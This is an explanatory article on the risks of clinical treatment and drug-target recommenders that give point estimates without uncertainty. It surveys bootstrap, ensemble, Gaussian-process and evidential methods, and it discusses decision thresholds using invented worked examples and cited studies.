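# Why recommendations without uncertainty are unsafe in clinical decision support and drug-target discovery

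## What these recommenders predict and what they leave out

A recommender is a computer system that scores or ranks options for a particular case. Streaming services use recommenders to pick films for a viewer, and researchers have applied the same methods to two medical problems. In clinical decision support (software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a patient), the options are treatments. In drug-target discovery, the options are proteins, because most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body (the drug's target) and researchers want to know which proteins a given compound will bind.

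Recommenders in both fields usually output a point estimate, a single best guess with no statement of its likely error. Luo, Liu and Peng (2023) note in *Calibrated geometric deep learning improves kinase–drug binding predictions* that most methods for predicting how compounds bind proteins give only point estimates. In *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of deployed recommenders in general.

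### A table with most of its cells empty

Film and treatment recommenders both start from a table, and *Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021) describes the two together. The cell in row i and column j holds the rating viewer i would give film j, or a health measure, such as heart rate, that patient i would have under treatment j. Most cells are empty because viewers have seen few of the films and patients have had few of the treatments. A model fills them with estimates, usually based on similar rows or columns, and then sorts the estimates.

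Here is an invented example with three drugs. The numbers run from 0 (poor outcome) to 1 (good outcome), and patient D is new.

| Patient | Similarity to D | Drug X | Drug Y | Drug Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – |
| C | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| D | | ? | ? | ? |

A simple neighbour method scores each drug by averaging its known outcomes, giving more weight to patients who resemble D. Drug X scores (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 1.5, or 0.64, and drug Y scores (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.9, or 0.63. Drug Z scores 0.30, based on one patient. The method recommends X because its score is highest.

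Real systems do this with more data and more care. In *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system*, Lange, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built a recommender for antipsychotic drugs from the hospital records of 1,152 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. Their best version used the seven most similar patients. In *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods*, Gräßer, Beckert and colleagues (2017) tried the approach on psoriasis, but their data were so sparse that the neighbour-based method could not make a recommendation for some patients. A missing recommendation at least lets a clinician see that there were too little data.

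The drug-target table has compounds for rows and proteins for columns. In *A linear interpretable model for drug target prediction*, Noto, Ferreyra and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat the task as a recommendation problem. They enter a 1 for each interaction that experiments have established and a 0 everywhere else, and the model predicts which zeros should be ones. A second invented table uses the same convention.

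| Compound | Similarity to 4 | Protein P | Protein Q | Protein R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | | ? | ? | ? |

The simplest version of the method scores each protein for compound 4 by adding up compound 4's similarities to the compounds recorded as binding that protein. The scores are 1.2 for P, 0.5 for R and 0.4 for Q, so a laboratory working down the list would test P first and Q last. But a 0 in the data can mean either that a test found no binding or that nobody ran the test. If compounds 1 and 2 do bind Q but nobody tested them, Q should have scored 1.6 and come first.

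Experiments are missing for most drug-target pairs. The main dataset of Noto and colleagues has 1,923 known interactions among 549 drugs and 424 proteins, or 0.82% of the possible pairs. ChEMBL, a large public database of measurements on drug-like compounds, is even sparser. *Data-driven strategies for drug repurposing* reports that it holds over 21 million measurements for more than 2.4 million compounds and 16,000 targets. Roughly one possible pair in 1,800 therefore has a value, or fewer if some measurements repeat.

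The cells are not empty at random either, because people watch films they expect to like and doctors prescribe drugs they expect to work. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016), which compares recommending an item to giving a patient a treatment, shows how badly this can distort a model's apparent accuracy. The paper takes a complete table of film ratings, reveals about 5% of it in the lopsided pattern that real users produce, and compares two deliberately flawed sets of predictions. One set predicts five stars for some films that were rated one star. The other predicts five stars for an equal number that were rated four, which is a smaller mistake. Over the whole table, the average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the revealed ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better.

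*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that error measures taken over a whole table can hide large errors in particular cells. Each patient is one row of the table, and the decision about that patient usually depends on two or three cells in the row.

### What reaches the user

Users see very little of this. The brain-tumour tool in *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system* draws a survival curve for each treatment option and highlights the option with the largest estimated benefit. A lymphoma tool, described in *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma*, first shows the patient's percentage risk of progression within 24 months, next to a treatment recommendation. *Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer* computes one risk value per treatment and names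 the treatment it recommends. Drug-discovery tools typically produce a ranked list of targets to test.

If the screen showed only "drug X", patient D's doctor would not know that X beat Y by only 0.01. Nor would the doctor know that X's score came from two patients with very different outcomes, 0.8 and 0.4, while Y's came from two patients whose outcomes were closer together but who resembled D less. A full ranked list with scores would show the narrow margin, but not how much the patients' outcomes differed.

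Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence*, used the records of 38,049 patients to build a recommender for treating *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and cancer. They retrained it on different random portions of the data, so that each patient had fifty recommendations. For 19% of patients, no therapy made up more than half of the fifty. A doctor consulting any one of those models would still see one therapy at the top. de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, explain that a model with a single output leaves out other predictions that also fit the training data.

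It is less clear how much this matters for the *H. pylori* patients. The two best-scoring therapies averaged 0.92 and 0.90, and when options are that close, models may disagree about which is best without much harm. Higgins and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 alongside those averages, but these measure how scores vary between patients, not how wrong a given patient's score might be.

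### Scores, probabilities, intervals and sets

It is easy to mistake one kind of output for another, particularly when several of them run from 0 to 1.

A ranking score only has to put the options in a sensible order. The 1.2 for protein P can't be a probability because it is above 1, but a reader could mistake a score of 0.7 for a 70% chance of some outcome. The antipsychotic system's "affinity score" averages four things (time between admissions, time between changes of drug, length of stay and number of visits), then adds a small bonus if the patient never switched drugs or subtracts a penalty if they did.

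A model's scores can become much less accurate while its ranking worsens only moderately. When Lange and colleagues tested their model on 32 patients from a Chicago hospital system, its root-mean-square error rose from 0.116 to 0.498. On 66 patients from an earlier period at the original hospital, the error was 0.578. Scores run from 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 for every patient would give an error of at most 0.5. Yet the quality of the top three recommendations fell only from 0.490 to 0.432 and 0.359, respectively, on a measure where 1 is perfect. These samples are small, but they suggest that a usable ranking is not evidence that the underlying scores are accurate.

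A probability can be checked against outcomes, but it is still a point estimate, a single best guess at a risk. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of relapse. If that figure comes from 3 relapses among 10 similar patients, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it comes from 3,000 relapses among 10,000, the interval runs from about 29% to 31%. The screen shows 30% in both cases. That figure expresses uncertainty about whether this patient will relapse, but not about the 30% itself. Replacing a yes-or-no answer with a percentage therefore does not fully solve the problem with point estimates.

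An interval gives a range around an estimate. Researchers usually report binding affinity, how tightly a compound binds a protein, on a logarithmic scale such as pKd, where one unit is a tenfold change. If a model predicts a pKd of 7 with a 95% interval from 5.5 to 8.5, the strongest plausible binding is a thousand times tighter than the weakest. A prediction of 7 with an interval from 6.8 to 7.2 is a much better reason to buy the compound.

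A prediction set is a list of options built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, so it may hold one option for an easy case and several for a hard one. A "top three" list always has three entries, however sure the model is, and comes with no guarantee of how often they include the right answer. Sets suit prescribing because several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient, as Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*. They add that leaving out a drug matters less when the set contains a closely related one.

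Probabilities and intervals are only as reliable as their calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency of actual outcomes. Among patients given a 30% risk of relapse by a calibrated model, about 30 in every 100 relapse.

In recommender research, "calibration" can also mean matching suggestions to a user's mix of tastes. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys 53 papers on this kind of calibration. In the standard example, a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance. A list could meet that standard without containing any information about how reliable its entries are.

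### When the stakes are high

Few people mind that a film recommender doesn't report uncertainty, because a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most, the viewer can stop watching, and the service can try again the next day. A setting becomes high-stakes as these conditions fail, so that one kind of error does far more harm than the other, the harm is hard to undo, and there are few chances to learn from the result.

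In prescribing, withholding an effective drug and giving a harmful one have different consequences, and some harms are permanent. Feedback is also poor, because doctors can't observe how a patient who took one drug would have responded to another in the same circumstances. Higgins and colleagues had to compare patients whose doctors chose the recommended therapy, 94.1% of whom were cured of the infection, with the rest, of whom 88.1% were cured. This is an association, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Lange and colleagues looked at 163 cases where the clinician's choice was outside the model's top three. The clinicians' choices did better by 0.122 points, but this compares observed outcomes with the model's own predictions for drugs the patients never took.

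A screening campaign, in which a laboratory tests many compounds or targets to find the few that bind, falls somewhere in between. Errors usually waste money and time. Luo and colleagues warn that picking top candidates on point estimates alone may produce false positives, which the next experiment will normally expose. It is more serious to miss an off-target effect, where the drug also binds an unintended protein. Luo and colleagues work on kinases, a family of proteins that regulate cell activity. Most kinase drugs bind in a pocket that is similar across the family, so they tend to bind several kinases at once, and some of this extra binding may cause adverse effects. If a model ranks an unintended target low, the laboratory has no reason to test it, and the mistake may stay hidden until the drug is given to animals or people.

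### The argument

The case against recommendations without uncertainty has four premises.

1. A single number or ranked list hides doubt that is relevant to the decision.
2. Knowing about that doubt changes which action is right.
3. A system can estimate the doubt reliably for the case at hand.
4. People, or the procedures that act on the output, use the estimate well.

If all four hold in settings where errors have serious consequences, a recommender that gives only its best guess is unsafe there, and it should report calibrated uncertainty with its recommendations.

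The examples so far mostly support the claim that single numbers hide uncertainty. They give much less support to the claim that hiding it makes recommendations unsafe. A doctor who must choose between X and Y today, with no further test or referral available, may do best to choose the one with the higher estimate, however uncertain it is. In that case, knowing the uncertainty would not change the decision. An interval that is too narrow could be worse than none, because it encourages too much trust in the model. An accurate interval doesn't help a patient if the clinician ignores or misreads it. After reviewing 53 papers on medical signals such as heart and brain recordings, de Jong and colleagues judged the methods for estimating uncertainty promising and called for research on how people would interact with them in a clinic.

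## Two kinds of uncertainty and how models estimate them

A prediction about a patient can be wrong by chance. Patients with identical records still have different outcomes, so even a perfect model could only give probabilities. This is outcome uncertainty, often called aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction can also be wrong because the model is flawed, perhaps from learning from too few patients or from patients unlike this one. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty.

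When the uncertainty comes from chance, a doctor would choose a plan that copes with either result, but when it comes from an unreliable model, they would seek another test, a second opinion or better data.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Anna and Ben each have an estimated 50% risk of relapse. Anna's estimate is based on thousands of similar patients and is almost exactly right. Ben's is the average of two equally credible models, one giving 10% and the other 90%. Anyone betting on a relapse should accept the same odds for both.

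A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). For Anna, this is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, all of it outcome uncertainty. For Ben, both models imply an outcome variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The two candidate risks also lie 0.4 either side of their average, which adds 0.4², or 0.16, of model uncertainty. Ben's total is also 0.25, but nearly two-thirds of it would disappear if his doctor found out which model was right, and so whether he was fairly safe or very likely to relapse.

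The difference also shows up in groups of patients. Among 100 patients like Anna, about 50 will relapse. If the same model is right for all 100 patients like Ben, either about 10 or about 90 of them will relapse.

Noise in a laboratory assay is harder to classify. Two runs of the same binding experiment rarely give the same number. In *Combining Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty Quantification for Improved Bioactivity Modeling*, Khalil, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) count measurement noise as outcome uncertainty and warn that pooling results from different assays can add a lot of it. If repeat runs scatter by 0.5 pKd units, no model can predict the next reading more closely than that, however many compounds it learns from. But the laboratory can halve the scatter to 0.25 by averaging four runs. If some of the scatter comes from laboratories following different protocols, recording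 the protocol lets a model predict part of it.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that every patient belongs to an unlimited number of groups, and that the patient's risk depends on which group is used. If a new blood marker splits patients with a 30% risk into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 50%, some of what looked like chance was missing information. Outcome uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains given the measurements in use.

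The third case is a patient unlike any in the training data, such as a 19-year-old whose risk is estimated by a model trained on people over 40. A doctor who had seen many such patients might predict her outcome quite well. Nearly all the uncertainty is model uncertainty, which is hardest to measure in this case because there are no similar patients to check the model against. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch as a third source of uncertainty and argues that the usual two kinds don't separate cleanly.

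Other critics go further. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division is too simple for machine learning and that researchers use the terms in different ways. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of model uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, and cites earlier work that separates the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced. The assay supports this criticism, since its noise comes from chance but a laboratory can still reduce it. The reverse may be true in a very rare disease, where the uncertainty is about the model but the patients needed to resolve it don't exist. The labels are still useful for asking whether it would help more to measure something else about this patient or to learn from more patients like her.

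### A patient's outcome and a patient's risk

An interval around a prediction can describe what will happen to this patient, or it can describe the average for patients like this one.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, and individual responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. If we estimate the average from n similar patients, the 95% interval for the average response is 10 ± 1.96 × 8/√n. The interval for one new patient's response is 10 ± 1.96 × 8 × √(1 + 1/n).

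| Similar patients (n) | Interval for the average response | Interval for this patient's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 to 15.0 | −6.4 to 26.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 to 11.6 | −5.8 to 25.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 to 10.2 | −5.7 to 25.7 |

More data narrow the interval for the average change in blood pressure almost to a point but barely change the interval for the patient, whose blood pressure might still fall by 25 points or rise by 5. The patient's interval is always at least as wide as the average's because it includes uncertainty about the average as well as chance variation.

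When the outcome is yes-or-no, the average is a risk. In the earlier example of 10,000 similar patients, the risk of relapse was 30%, with an interval from 29% to 31%. A doctor would be wrong to read that narrow interval as a measure of how predictable a patient's future is. A new patient will still either relapse or not, and at 95% confidence neither can be ruled out. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest how a doctor might explain a 30% risk of dying within five years. The doctor could say that out of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 70 should be alive in five years and about 30 should have died, but nobody knows which group this patient will be in.

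A chemist choosing compounds often needs the average assay reading, because it corresponds to how tightly a compound binds. An interval for the next reading also includes assay noise.

An interval for the average is narrow only if the data contain many similar cases, and even a large dataset may contain few cases similar to a particular patient. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that focusing on one patient's exact characteristics shrinks the effective sample, so standard methods produce wide intervals.

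### How far one patient's risk can move

Riley and colleagues recommend that clinical prediction models indicate how uncertain each risk estimate is. CRASH, which predicts outcomes after a head injury, is one of the few tools that already do this. IMPACT, another head-injury tool, shows no interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval is a high risk, so it supports the impression given by the estimate alone. If the interval instead ran from 0.081 to 0.891, a contrasting example from Riley and colleagues, the tool would be of doubtful use for that patient.

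Their second example shows how the size of the dataset affects uncertainty. The team used data from 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died, to model the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They then built a second model from a random 500 of those patients, 35 of whom died, using the same method and the same eight candidate predictors, including age and blood pressure. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A hospital might reasonably treat a patient with a risk of 0.08 very differently from one with a risk of 0.58.

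The usual checks would not have exposed the problem. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that used the same data, also reports each model's C statistic. This is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The small model scored 0.82 and the large one 0.80. Yet when the team refitted the small model to reshuffled versions of its data, a patient with an original risk of 0.2 received risks from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the large model. The C statistic summarises how a model ranks all the patients, so it can stay steady while individual risks vary widely.

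Even the large model explained only about 21% of the variation in who died. It could estimate quite precisely that a patient's risk of death was around 0.2, but whether the patient died still depended largely on chance or on factors the model didn't include.

Model uncertainty is also greater for some patients than others. Riley and colleagues report that risk estimates are less certain for people who are under-represented in the original dataset, particularly those with rare combinations of characteristics. They describe a model of emergency care after chemotherapy whose predictions were less certain for Black patients than for Asian, White or other patients. Some patients who need treatment or monitoring may therefore not get it. But an interval helps only if the problem is a lack of data. If a hospital has systematically under-recorded a group's illnesses, a model can produce a narrow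 interval around the wrong risk.

Much of Riley and colleagues' case for these intervals is that the people who build, review and approve models need to know when the evidence is thin. They don't want doctors to show the intervals to every patient. They add that averaging over the plausible models can change the best estimate itself, by enough to reverse the decision in their prostate biopsy example.

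### When researchers make different choices

The intervals for CRASH and for the heart-attack models treat the model's design as fixed. They show how the risk might have changed with different patients, but not with a different choice of predictors or another way of handling missing data.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, studied such choices using QRISK2, which English family doctors used to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. National guidelines recommended considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10%. Using the records of 3.86 million people, they fitted a model with the same predictors as QRISK2. They then added the extra predictors from QRISK3, its successor, followed by other known risk factors such as alcohol abuse and anxiety, the calendar year,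 and the region of England. Finally, they changed how they filled in missing measurements.

For women to whom the first model gave a risk between 9% and 10%, just under the threshold for a statin, the average 95% confidence interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%, so their risks seemed to be known very precisely. With QRISK3's predictors, the middle 95% of the same women had risks from 8.0% to 13.5%. After all the changes, the range was 4.4% to 16.3%. The C statistic for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

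Some of this spread reflects better information rather than uncertainty, since a model with more information should separate women whom a cruder model treated alike. The largest shift came from the calendar year and was arguably a correction, because rates of cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year and QRISK2 did not account for this. Still, in the study, an interval less than one percentage point wide did not reflect how far a defensible change to the model could move someone's risk. The researchers estimated that the first model put about 6.7 million people in England above the 10% threshold in 2016, and that the final version would have moved 3.8 million of them below it.

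Later work separated the causes more carefully. In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) kept the design fixed and varied only the patients, fitting 1,000 models at each sample size. For each person, they recorded the range containing the middle 90% of the predicted risks. For women with a risk of 9% to 10%, the typical range was 1.6 percentage points wide with models fitted to 100,000 patients. It was 5.2 points wide with 10,000 patients, roughly the number used to develop several widely used heart-risk tools, and 14.4 points wide with 1,434, the minimum under a recent formula for avoiding overfitting.

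Two other studies of English records had similar findings. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* reports that patients' QRISK3 risks changed substantially when the model accounted for differences between general practices. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, a study of 3.6 million patients, found that different types of model gave the same patients very different risks.

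Barreñada and colleagues varied both the design and the training sample of models that estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining or completing the data, and three hospitals as the source of patients, which made 594 designs. They fitted each design to 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. More training data removed most of the variation due to sampling but very little of the variation due to design. With the design fixed, the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks spanned 0.22 on average when the models learned from 400 patients and 0.04 when they learned from 10,000. With the design varying, the span was 0.46 with 400 patients and 0.39 with 10,000.

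A careful team would have rejected some of those 59,400 models, and the worst were useless for deciding whom to send for specialist surgery. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from 1,022 real patients. But every model used the same six predictors, which probably reduced the spread. The exact figure of 0.39 is not very reliable, but the difference between it and 0.04 is too large to dismiss.

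Barreñada and colleagues argue that hospitals are still justified in using such models, because a model can improve results across a population even when its estimates for individuals are unstable.

### Bootstrap refitting

Researchers can estimate these uncertainties in several ways, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) finds that few of these methods have reached everyday clinical use. The simplest to explain is the bootstrap, which was used to calculate the intervals for the heart-attack models. Riley and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

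1. Build the model from the original n patients and record its prediction for each person.
2. Draw a new sample of n patients at random from the original ones, returning each to the pool after drawing. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original process, including the selection of predictors.
4. Record the new model's prediction for each of the original patients.
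5. Repeat the sampling, fitting and recording at least 200 times.
6. For each patient, sort the predictions and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval.

In the earlier case, 3 of 10 similar patients relapsed. Some bootstrap samples of those ten will contain no relapses and others will contain six, and the 95% bootstrap interval for the relapse risk runs from 0% to 60%. This roughly agrees with the standard interval of 7% to 65%, but a risk of zero is hard to believe when three similar patients have relapsed, so the bootstrap is crude when data are very scarce.

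The bootstrap measures only the part of model uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. It works with any type of model, but every repetition means building the model again, which is quick for a regression and takes a great deal of computation for a large neural network. For an ordinary regression such as CRASH, a formula can convert the statistical errors in the model's coefficients into an interval with less computation.

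Its main weakness is that all the refitted models share the same design and draw on the same patients. If the hospital's patients differ from those elsewhere, the patients in every bootstrap sample will too. A practical obstacle is that someone who receives only the finished model can't calculate the intervals, so its developers have to release the refitted models or equivalent information with it.

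### Ensembles of networks

A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, which start at random values and change gradually during training. Networks that start from different values fit the training data about equally well but may disagree on other data. To build an ensemble, researchers train several networks separately, average their predictions, and treat the disagreement between them as model uncertainty. If each network also estimates how noisy the outcome is, the ensemble covers both kinds of uncertainty. The total variance is then the average of the networks' noise variances plus the variance of their predictions, the same sum as for Anna and Ben.

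In an invented example, an ensemble of three networks predicts pKd for two compounds. For the first, the networks predict 6, 7 and 8, and each estimates a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The noise variance is 0.25 and the disagreement adds 0.67, so the 95% interval is about 5.1 to 8.9. For the second, they predict 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.9. The noise variance is 0.81 and the disagreement adds less than 0.01, so the interval is about 5.2 to 8.8. Although the intervals are almost identical, data on similar compounds should help with the first compound, where the networks disagree, while the laboratory would do better to repeat the measurement for the second, where noise dominates.

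This method requires training many networks. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with less computation by training one network and making many predictions with it, switching off a random selection of its connections each time. Khalil and colleagues warn that its estimates can be inconsistent, because they depend on how many connections are switched off and how often.

Ensembles underestimate model uncertainty when all their networks make similar errors. For example, straight lines fitted to data that follow a curve will all be much the same, so the disagreement between them is small, and the gap between the lines and the data looks like noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) demonstrates that when a model is too rigid, the estimate of outcome uncertainty exceeds the true noise. It also cites evidence that measured model uncertainty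 can collapse as networks grow larger. A doctor who saw such an estimate might mistake a fault in the model for chance variation in patient outcomes.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assigns more uncertainty to a prediction the further the case lies from the training data. It uses a measure of similarity between cases and assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes.

The simplest case has one known patient, whose similarity to the new patient is k, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the variance before seeing any data is 1 and there is no measurement noise, the remaining variance is 1 − k². A similarity of 0.9 leaves a variance of 0.19, while a similarity of 0.3 leaves 0.91, almost as much as with no data. If the known patient did 2 points better than average, the new patient's predicted result is k × 2 points above average, which is 1.8 points at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.6 points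 at 0.3. With many known patients, the formula also accounts for how similar they are to each other, and a separate term can represent noise in the outcome.

This gives a direct measure of model uncertainty, but the standard calculation needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many patients. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as putting an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) compares this hybrid with an ordinary ensemble, focusing on patients unlike any in the training data.

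The study used the records of 21,139 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. The ensemble and the hybrid predicted deaths equally well. The researchers then replaced parts of real records and checked whether each model's uncertainty rose above a set threshold. When the replacements were random numbers, the ensemble missed 1.6% of the altered records and the hybrid missed fewer than 0.7%. When the replacements were real entries from other patients' records, which is closer to what a hospital might see, the ensemble missed 33.7% and the hybrid 22.3%.

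The hybrid was clearly better, but not good enough to rely on. It missed more than a fifth of the altered patients, even though the researchers had set the threshold so that it also flagged 30% of ordinary ones. The altered patients were also artificial, and some had only a few changed entries, so they may poorly represent the unusual patients a hospital sees.

The underlying difficulty is that nobody has a reliable way to measure how similar two patients are when their records mix heart rates, drugs and laboratory results taken at different times. A Gaussian process with a poor measure of similarity can assign low uncertainty to the wrong patients. In this study, parts of the network also failed to preserve distances between patients, which the researchers suggest is one reason for the missed cases.

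### Evidential learning

Evidential learning is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with one network in a single pass. For a quantity such as binding affinity, the network outputs a best guess, γ, and three numbers that describe the uncertainty, α, β and ν. The estimated noise variance is β/(α − 1), and dividing it by ν gives the model uncertainty.

ν plays the same role as n, the number of similar patients in the blood-pressure example, where the variance of the average was the individual variance divided by n. If the noise variance is 0.5 and ν is 10, the model uncertainty is 0.05. If ν is only 0.5, as it ideally would be for an unfamiliar compound, the model uncertainty is 1.

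However, the network learns to produce a value for ν instead of counting similar cases, and the training data contain only outcomes, with no correct values of ν to learn from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* cites a 2022 proof that this kind of training does not reward faithful estimates of model uncertainty. It also presents a theorem about ensembles, in which ordinary training destroys the disagreement that is supposed to indicate model uncertainty. Evidential networks take little compute to run, but there is less reason to expect their estimates of model uncertainty to be reliable far from the training data.

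### The methods side by side on drug data

Khalil and colleagues tested several of these methods on a large, curated set of measurements of how compounds act on human proteins. In one test, the test compounds had chemical cores similar to those in the training data. In the other, whole families of cores were missing from training, as happens when a company explores new chemistry. The team also proposed its own combination, an ensemble of ten evidential networks.

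The table shows the researchers' results for measurements of binding strength, with error in the same logarithmic units as pKd. They calculated the rejection score by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and tracking how far the error fell. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Computing cost (GPU-hours per run) | Error, familiar chemistry | Error, new chemistry | Rejection score, familiar | Rejection score, new |
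|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noise estimate only | 1.3 | 0.639 | 1.102 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.5 | 0.641 | 1.101 | 0.679 | 0.851 |
| One evidential network | 4.7 | 0.624 | 1.061 | 0.615 | 0.844 |
| Ten evidential networks | 8.8 | 0.573 | 0.998 | 0.613 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 111.4 | 0.595 | 1.097 | 0.607 | 0.842 |
| Discarding at random | – | – | – | 0.949 | 0.950 |

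The single network with only a noise estimate had a slightly worse rejection score than discarding predictions at random, for both types of measurement in the study. Estimating outcome uncertainty alone did not help find the predictions that were most wrong. All the methods that also estimated model uncertainty did much better.

Their advantage shrank on new compounds, where predictions were far less accurate and the advantage was most needed. The best rejection score was 0.34 below random on familiar compounds but only 0.12 below on new ones.

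Khalil and colleagues recommend their ten evidential networks, which had the lowest error in every test and needed less than a tenth of the computation of the large ensemble. The main results don't include an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction comes from evidential learning and how much from training fewer networks. The large ensemble was slightly better at identifying bad predictions in three of the four tests.

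The study also measured calibration and found the evidential methods slightly overconfident, particularly on new chemistry. But it calculated the calibration scores from the noise estimates alone, leaving out model uncertainty, so the scores don't show whether an interval that included both kinds of uncertainty would contain the measured value as often as it should.

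## When knowing the uncertainty changes the decision

The strongest objection to the claim that recommendations without uncertainty are unsafe is that a doctor may have no use for an interval around a patient's risk. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the doctor has to choose now, that advice holds however uncertain the estimates are, which suggests that a recommender need only supply a good best guess.

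### Two buses

In 2023, a group of statisticians who work on clinical prediction models gave the example of a traveller who must take one of two buses to catch a train. Past journeys suggest that the downtown bus arrives in time 70% of the time and the crosstown bus 67%. There are so few data that the downtown bus could be 13 percentage points better or 7 points worse, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The traveller should take the downtown bus anyway, because tossing a coin would give a 68.5% chance of catching the train instead of 70%. Even a lead of half a point would be enough reason to choose it.

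The statisticians object to confidence intervals and p values for a model's net benefit; they weren't discussing intervals for one patient's risk. Net benefit measures whether using the model on a group of patients does more good than treating all of them or none. It counts the patients who rightly get treatment, then subtracts those who get it unnecessarily, weighted by how much harm that does.

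In the main example, researchers test a prostate cancer model on 600 men who would all currently have a biopsy. The model would spare a net 9 men in every 100 a biopsy, but the p value for its advantage over biopsying everyone is 0.058. A hospital that insisted on statistical significance would keep biopsying everyone. The study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of reaching significance. If the men wanted a biopsy at a 5% risk instead of 10%, even 250,000 men would probably be too few.

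### The decision threshold

The same reasoning applies to one patient. Suppose an unnecessary biopsy costs U and a missed cancer costs M, each compared with the right decision for that man. If his probability of cancer is p, a biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p) × U and no biopsy has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal when

p = U / (U + M).

The decision threshold is the probability at which acting becomes better than not acting. A man whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold is 5%, he treats it as 19 times worse.

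The formula uses only one fact about the patient, p. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, both had a 50% risk of relapse, but Ben's was the average of two equally credible models giving 10% and 90%. Suppose a treatment prevents relapse, giving it unnecessarily does 3 units of harm, and an untreated relapse does 7, so the threshold for treating is a 30% risk. Treating Anna has an expected harm of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, compared with 3.5 for leaving her untreated. For Ben, the expected harm of treatment is 0.9 × 3 if the first model is right and 0.1 × 3 if the second is, which also averages 1.5. Expected harm changes in a straight line with p, so only the average of p matters, and the doctor should treat both patients.

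Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, also conclude that someone who wants the best expected result, and has no information beyond what the model uses, needs only the calibrated probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that acting on calibrated probabilities gives the best average result of any rule based on the predictions alone. But calibration doesn't guarantee a good result. If 25% of men have cancer, a model that gives every man a 25% risk is perfectly calibrated, and all of them would have a biopsy at a 10% risk threshold.

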